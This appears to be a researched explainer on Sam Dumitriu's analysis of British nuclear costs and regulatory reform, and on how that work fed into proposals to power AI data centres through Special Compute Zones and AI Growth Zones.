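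Thomas also warned against trusting forecasts of electricity demand, including the assumption that AI will increase it sharply. In 2005 the government expected demand to grow by 25% by now, but it fell by 22%. Thomas put the difference at 160 terawatt-hours, about what 24 GW of nuclear plants, the government's target for 2050, would produce. He said a country must live with a wrong decision on a nuclear plant for decades but can change course on insulation or offshore wind much sooner.

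Parr argued that falling storage costs have weakened the case for nuclear. The official assessment of Sizewell C's value for money used storage costs from a 2018 analysis, and lithium-ion batteries have more than halved in price since. He cited modelling from Imperial College London, UCL and LUT University in Finland in which building a lot of nuclear, or any at all, is not a very cost-effective way to supply power. He admitted that batteries don't solve the whole problem, and described a big nuclear programme as a bet against innovation in long-duration storage.

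Dumitriu replied that the cost of storage depends on how often a battery is used. One that charges and discharges every day spreads its cost over hundreds of cycles a year, while one that stores summer power for winter has to earn its whole year's income from a single cycle. When renewables reach 80% or 90% of supply, he said, the grid needs expensive long-duration storage, and some nuclear power reduces that need. He still expects offshore wind and solar to provide the majority of supply.

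This is his best answer on the subject. Cheaper lithium-ion batteries don't refute it, because he is talking about power supply over weeks and seasons. But it shows only that some steady power is valuable, and how much Britain should pay for it depends on the cost of the alternatives. When the MP Wera Hobhouse said that constant output doesn't fill the gaps left by wind, Dumitriu noted that French reactors adjust their output as solar output changes. He conceded that this hurts their economics, since a reactor costs nearly as much to own when it is idle as when it is running.

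Nuclear power also needs less land than solar or onshore wind. Dumitriu said that matching Hinkley's output from its 430 acres would take 130,000 acres of solar panels or 250,000 acres of onshore wind farm, though much of the land between turbines stays free for other uses. His Spectator article put the solar farm at only twice the size of Oxford, or about 23,000 acres, and the two figures can't both be right. Renew Extra Weekly answered that offshore wind takes no land.

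People have had the same argument about other models. When the climate news website Carbon Brief checked a report that found gas and nuclear cheaper than renewables, experts told it that credible assumptions would reverse the result.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

In early 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, commissioned an independent review of nuclear regulation led by the economist John Fingleton. That November, Fingleton's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reported that Britain was the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power and blamed "systematic regulatory failure", according to Semafor's *UK most expensive place to build nuclear power, report shows*. At the hearing a few weeks later, Dumitriu said it was essential to implement the taskforce's recommendations in full.

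The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, and promised to finish implementing them by the end of 2027 if parliament's timetable allowed. It would create a Nuclear Commission to settle disagreements between regulators, with the ONR leading in the meantime. The ONR would also gain the power to consider economic growth, climate and national security, which partly addresses the incentives Dumitriu complained about. Ministers agreed that the industry's interpretation of risk under ALARP had become too cautious. They called the ONR's dose target for the public, 0.02 millisieverts, overly conservative. Wylfa's filters would have reduced the dose by one two-hundredth of that amount. Ministers promised to define in law when a safety measure's cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit, but did not change the legal dose limits.

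The government was more cautious about nature, saying only that it would "explore" special environmental plans for nuclear sites. Dumitriu told the committee that he liked Fingleton's idea of letting developers meet their habitat obligations by paying into a fund, at a rate he remembered as about £1 million an acre. Hinkley's payment would be £430 million, well below the £700 million for fish protection.

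Dumitriu also repeated the taskforce's comparison with a scheme that removed a weir for about £200,000 and opened some 180 kilometres of river habitat to salmon. Carbonez (2026) reports in *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* that the speakers at Hinkley should save fewer than one salmon a year. They would mostly save twaite shad, between about 100 and 528 a year. Removing the weir is better value for salmon, but it replaces the speakers only if shad can use the river too.

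The government has moved partway towards the playbook's position on foreign approvals. In November 2025 it asked regulators to recognise credible assessments from international partners. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026) announced a policy for using foreign regulators' judgements and an aim to assess a design within two years. British regulators will draw on foreign work, but Britain Remade wanted them to accept it by default.

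The resemblance is not enough to credit Dumitriu with the change. The Tony Blair Institute's *Revitalising Nuclear* also called for Britain to recognise approvals from trusted regulators abroad. Britain and the United States had already agreed to recognise each other's safety analyses when ConservativeHome ran its article on the playbook.

Progress since March has been slow. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, has kept the policy. But according to the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by late September, and some clarifications, including one on how to define risk, were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Fingleton warned the same month that "risk aversion" in Whitehall could hold back the expansion of nuclear power (nuclear-news, 2026,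 *Don’t get ‘locked in’ by EU rules, top nuclear adviser warns Burnham*).

Opponents think the reforms are a mistake. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives, and that it is playing down the safety risks. Some supporters of nuclear power worry that regulatory change won't be enough. An article in the political magazine The Critic welcomed the reforms but said they would also need a functioning national programme. Dumitriu made a similar point to the committee, saying that the best way to build up British suppliers is to commit to a long series of projects, because nobody will open a factory in Britain while the orders are coming in elsewhere.

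## How did his work come to bear on AI data centres?

Dumitriu's research on nuclear costs entered the debate about AI mainly through other people's work. The clearest case is *Getting AI datacentres in the UK*, a policy report published by Inference Magazine in late 2024. Wiseman and colleagues (as listed in the essayist Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory*) argued that Britain should build nuclear reactors to power AI data centres, in areas where both would have legal approval by default. Their acknowledgements described Dumitriu's analysis of nuclear power and infrastructure costs as "instrumental".

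### What the proposal took from him

Readers can easily check this acknowledgement against the endnotes. The chapter on why British reactors are so expensive draws on Britain Remade's work, and its price for South Korean reactors matches the group's figure. Wiseman and colleagues put Hinkley Point C at about 4.5 times that price per megawatt. They also repeated the claim about 7,000 design changes, but noted that the regulator disputes it.

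Wiseman and colleagues thank Dumitriu in three endnotes for material in his newsletter. He had pointed out that Spain and the European Union fast-track renewable energy in certain areas, and that ministers spent an average of 22 months on large infrastructure applications in 2020. He had also suggested that Britain accept reactors that foreign regulators have approved. He therefore supplied much of the analysis of the problem and some of the solution, but the design of the zones and the proposal itself were theirs.

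Citing a report by Dumitriu, they wrote that EDF had spent "hundreds of millions" on underwater speakers at Hinkley to deter roughly 112 fish. The spending figure looks wrong, as Dumitriu later told MPs that the speakers would cost about £50 million.

The comparison with South Korea matters most in Inference Magazine's analysis of nuclear power versus renewables. Wiseman and colleagues modelled a steady one-gigawatt supply from solar, onshore wind, batteries and gas. The cheapest mix cost £106 per megawatt-hour, needed over 200 square kilometres of land and still got 28% of its electricity from gas. They put Hinkley's power at £143 per megawatt-hour, but calculated that nuclear would be 37% cheaper than the mix if Britain closed two thirds of its cost gap with South Korea.

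If electricity prices fall in line with construction costs, nuclear would match the British mix after closing only a third of the gap. Building at French prices would roughly achieve that. But investors can also go to Texas, where Wiseman and colleagues estimated that an equally clean mix would cost £74. To match that, British nuclear would have to close more than 60% of the gap. Attracting AI data centres with cheap nuclear power is therefore much harder than beating British renewables on price. The model also left out offshore wind, which Dumitriu expects to supply much of the electricity on a future grid.

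### How a Special Compute Zone would work

Inference Magazine calls these areas Special Compute Zones. Parliament would pass an act covering whole classes of land, namely ports and the sites of former power stations and steelworks. The science secretary could then add or remove sites. A bill that named particular sites instead might count as a "hybrid bill", which takes much longer to pass. Old industrial sites also have grid connections, and their previous use probably did at least as much environmental harm as a reactor would.

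A developer would make one application for the data centre, its power supply and the cables, and could build unless the science secretary objected within three months. Officials wouldn't weigh the costs and benefits of each project, because Parliament would have settled that question by creating the zone.

The developer would still have to meet fixed conditions. An American or European regulator would have to have approved the reactor already, and the plant would need emergency plans and limits on radiation doses. A payment into a rewilding fund could replace a site's own environmental assessment. Wiseman and colleagues also wanted the act to narrow the grounds for lawsuits, since a judicial review can delay construction by about two years.

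The Spanish precedent is encouraging but limited. Spain let some renewable projects skip the environmental assessment if no authority objected within two months, which reportedly doubled their speed. The exemption applied only to wind projects below 75 MW and solar projects below 150 MW, away from the most sensitive land.

A nuclear plant is a much bigger commitment. Sizewell C's environmental assessment ran to 44,260 pages, and nobody could review it properly in three months. The conditions would have to cover every serious problem in advance, and a nervous minister could defeat the scheme by objecting whenever a deadline approached. The plan makes more sense for a standard small modular reactor on an old coal site than for a large plant on a new coastal site.

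### Could technology companies pay for British reactors?

In December 2025, Dumitriu gave evidence to the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee. He said that Britain's debate about how to finance small modular reactors was immature, and that the most interesting option was to "get some of the US tech giants to pay for decarbonising our grid". He didn't say on what terms they would pay.

Pendleton and Schussler found in *Beyond the Hype* that large technology companies would rather buy electricity from reactors than own them. The companies usually do this through a power purchase agreement, which Pendleton and Schussler describe as a long-term contract to buy electricity from a generator at a fixed price. The developer can show the contract to lenders, who charge less interest when a project's income is secure.

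Cheaper borrowing makes a big difference to the cost of nuclear power. Inference Magazine cites an International Energy Agency calculation that electricity from an EPR costs less than half as much when capital costs 3% a year instead of 10%. Wiseman and colleagues estimated that interest made up two thirds of Hinkley's cost. They subtracted the price of a generic French EPR from Hinkley's total, so their "interest" includes the extra concrete, design changes and overruns, which a purchase contract would do little to reduce.

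An American deal shows how such a contract might work through a public grid. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, will buy up to 50 MW from Hermes-2, a reactor that Kairos Power is developing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The electricity will go into the utility's grid and help power data centres owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Other customers don't automatically gain from this. If a data centre uses as much electricity as its reactor produces, everyone else's supply is no cleaner than before. They gain if the reactor produces a surplus, or if the company pays the high price of the first few reactors and later ones cost less. Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer at MIT, made the second argument in Fortune (2024), saying the industry needs early customers who will pay a premium. But other customers lose if the government guarantees the project and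 they end up paying for overruns.

Later in the hearing, Wera Hobhouse asked whether reactors for heavy industry should stay off the grid entirely. Dumitriu told the committee that most of the power from many of these projects should go by private wire, a cable running directly from the power station to the customer, to attract international investment, with the grid as backup. This seems to conflict with decarbonising "our grid", since electricity on a private wire does not reach other customers. A private wire also avoids network fees, which Inference Magazine put at 20–25% of the cost of grid power. A data centre that still wants the grid as backup should pay its share of those fees.

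A data centre powered by a nuclear reactor will certainly need backup. Data centre operators typically promise 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. American reactors produce 92.5% of their maximum output, so the average reactor loses the equivalent of 27 days a year. An operator with several small modular reactors on one site could shut them down for maintenance at different times, but would still need another source of power.

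Dumitriu also suggested that customers like these could agree to stop drawing power from the grid at predictable times, to avoid raising its costs. He cited American studies finding that this flexibility lets a grid take on much more demand. It may be his most useful idea for AI, because it could get a data centre connected sooner whether or not anyone builds a reactor. The operator would need its own supply for those hours, though. By Inference Magazine's figures, an AI server costs $7,026 a month in capital and $1,872 to host, so leaving it idle wastes far more than it saves on electricity.

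He proposed letting the smallest reactors compete with technologies such as floating offshore wind for contracts for difference, which guarantee the price a generator receives for its electricity. Electricity customers, rather than a technology company, would fund that guarantee.

### What he has written about AI

Those remarks are about electricity, and no article by him on AI data centres or AI Growth Zones has been found at Britain Remade or the comment site CapX. Reletter's listing of *Notes on Growth* has no posts about AI either, but the posts it shows date from around the 2024 London mayoral election, so it is weak evidence of his more recent interests.

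None of this work deals with AI safety, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or AI regulation, so it provides no evidence of his views on them.

### Hartlepool, Cottam and London Gateway

Britain Remade's case for selling nuclear power directly to industry appeared on ConservativeHome after Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025. The article promoted the group's playbook and shared several of Dumitriu's examples, but it is unconfirmed whether he wrote it. It welcomed three deals with American reactor companies and argued that Britain attracts these companies because its industrial electricity is the most expensive in the developed world. Even before Russia invaded Ukraine, British industry paid almost twice as much for electricity as American industry. A reactor company could sell directly to factories for less than the grid price.

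High electricity prices give a reactor company room to compete, but they also drive away the customers it hopes to supply, because a company choosing where to put a data centre can pick a country where electricity is already cheap. The argument works better for a port or a chemical plant that is already in Britain and can't easily move.

Only one of the three deals was mainly about data centres. Holtec, EDF and the property company Tritax plan to put SMRs and data centres on the site of the Cottam coal-fired power station in Nottinghamshire. The project is worth an estimated £11 billion, according to *Much coverage of proposed UK/US nuclear co-operation*, a press digest from the anti-nuclear group CND Salisbury. Last Energy and the port company DP World want to install a micro-reactor at London Gateway port with £80 million of private investment.

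The largest plan is for up to 12 reactors at Hartlepool. Centrica and X-energy (2025) announced that they had signed a joint development agreement and named Hartlepool as their preferred first site, with a long-term target of 6 gigawatts (GW) across the country. That is more tentative than "a deal to build", as ConservativeHome described it.

Cottam has made some progress since. Holtec's reactor had completed its design assessment by the end of March 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Holtec small modular reactor completes nuclear regulators design assessment* (2026). The assessment doesn't give anyone permission to build at a particular site, and consultations on environmental permits for Cottam were still to come.

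The main doubt about the Hartlepool project is funding. Stephen Thomas told the committee that Centrica would probably go ahead only with a funding deal like Sizewell C's, in which customers start paying during construction. Fiona Rayment thought smaller reactors were less likely to need subsidies. Dumitriu replied that a subsidy would be "pretty worthy" if the project needed one, because high-temperature reactors could supply heat to industries that are hard to run on electricity. Thomas objected that X-energy's design reaches only about 650°C when 850°C is needed. Rayment answered that about 80% of industrial uses need 650°C or less, which supports much of the case for industrial heat but not the idea that private customers will pay for the reactors.

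### AI Growth Zones and the wait for power

The government chose AI Growth Zones, a milder policy than Special Compute Zones. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford recommended them in his AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and ministers endorsed all his recommendations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Burges Salmon's *Data centres AI growth zones in planning* lists the first zones as Oxfordshire, North and South Wales and the North East.

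CMS's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* summarises the measures that the science department published on 13 November 2025 to help the zones with planning consent, grid connections and energy prices. Wiseman and colleagues had identified the same obstacles a year earlier. But ministers set out to speed up the existing approval process, whereas a Special Compute Zone would replace it.

Many developers have applied to build data centres in Britain, although Wiseman and colleagues had claimed that none would choose to build an AI data centre there with new power. Electric Insights' *Britain’s AI ambitions depend on the grid* reports 140 proposals for about 50 GW of grid connections, as much as the country's peak demand. The head of VIRTUS Data Centres told a UK Parliament committee that his company's 225 MW was about 23% of the country's installed data centre capacity, which implies a total of roughly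 1 GW. Half of the proposed capacity has financial commitments, but some projects face waits of up to 15 years, and it is unclear how many will open.

Planning permission alone doesn't solve this. City AM's *Court ruling tests Britain’s £1bn data centre power plans* reports that the government has conceded that a court should quash its permission for a 90 MW data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire. The government had approved the project assuming the developer could arrange low-carbon energy later. The case supports Inference Magazine's idea of approving a data centre and its power supply together, but it also shows the risk of approving projects quickly and leaving the difficult questions for later.

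The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, warned that planning rules, environmental approvals and pressure on the grid could delay or derail projects despite more than £30 billion of private commitments, according to Workplace Insight's *Britain’s AI ambitions face delays from planning and energy challenges, report warns*. Some early projects are also small. Kao Data, itself a data centre operator, said the OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale site in the North East would start at around 10 MW and might grow to 40 MW, while the government's ambition is 500 MW per zone.

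Britain may also be competing for the wrong kind of data centre. One witness told a UK Parliament committee that companies can train large language models almost anywhere, so they do it where it makes economic sense, which currently isn't Britain. Data centres that answer users' requests more often need to be near customers. Electric Insights reports that two thirds of Britain's existing data centres are within 20 miles of London. Reactors are usually built well away from large populations, and Inference Magazine supported keeping population density among the conditions for approval, so the data centres that most need to be in Britain are the hardest to put next to a reactor.

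Timing is the biggest problem for everyone who wants to run data centres on nuclear power. Developers plan to build a data centre in 18–24 months, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *UK can only win global AI race with rapid nuclear rollout*, so one started now could open in 2028. Rayment told the committee that the most mature advanced reactors might be running by the mid-2030s or 2040. A technology company could sign a contract today for nuclear power in 2035, but its data centre would need another source of electricity for the first seven years. The Nuclear Industry Association, which wants more reactors, warns that this will often be gas.
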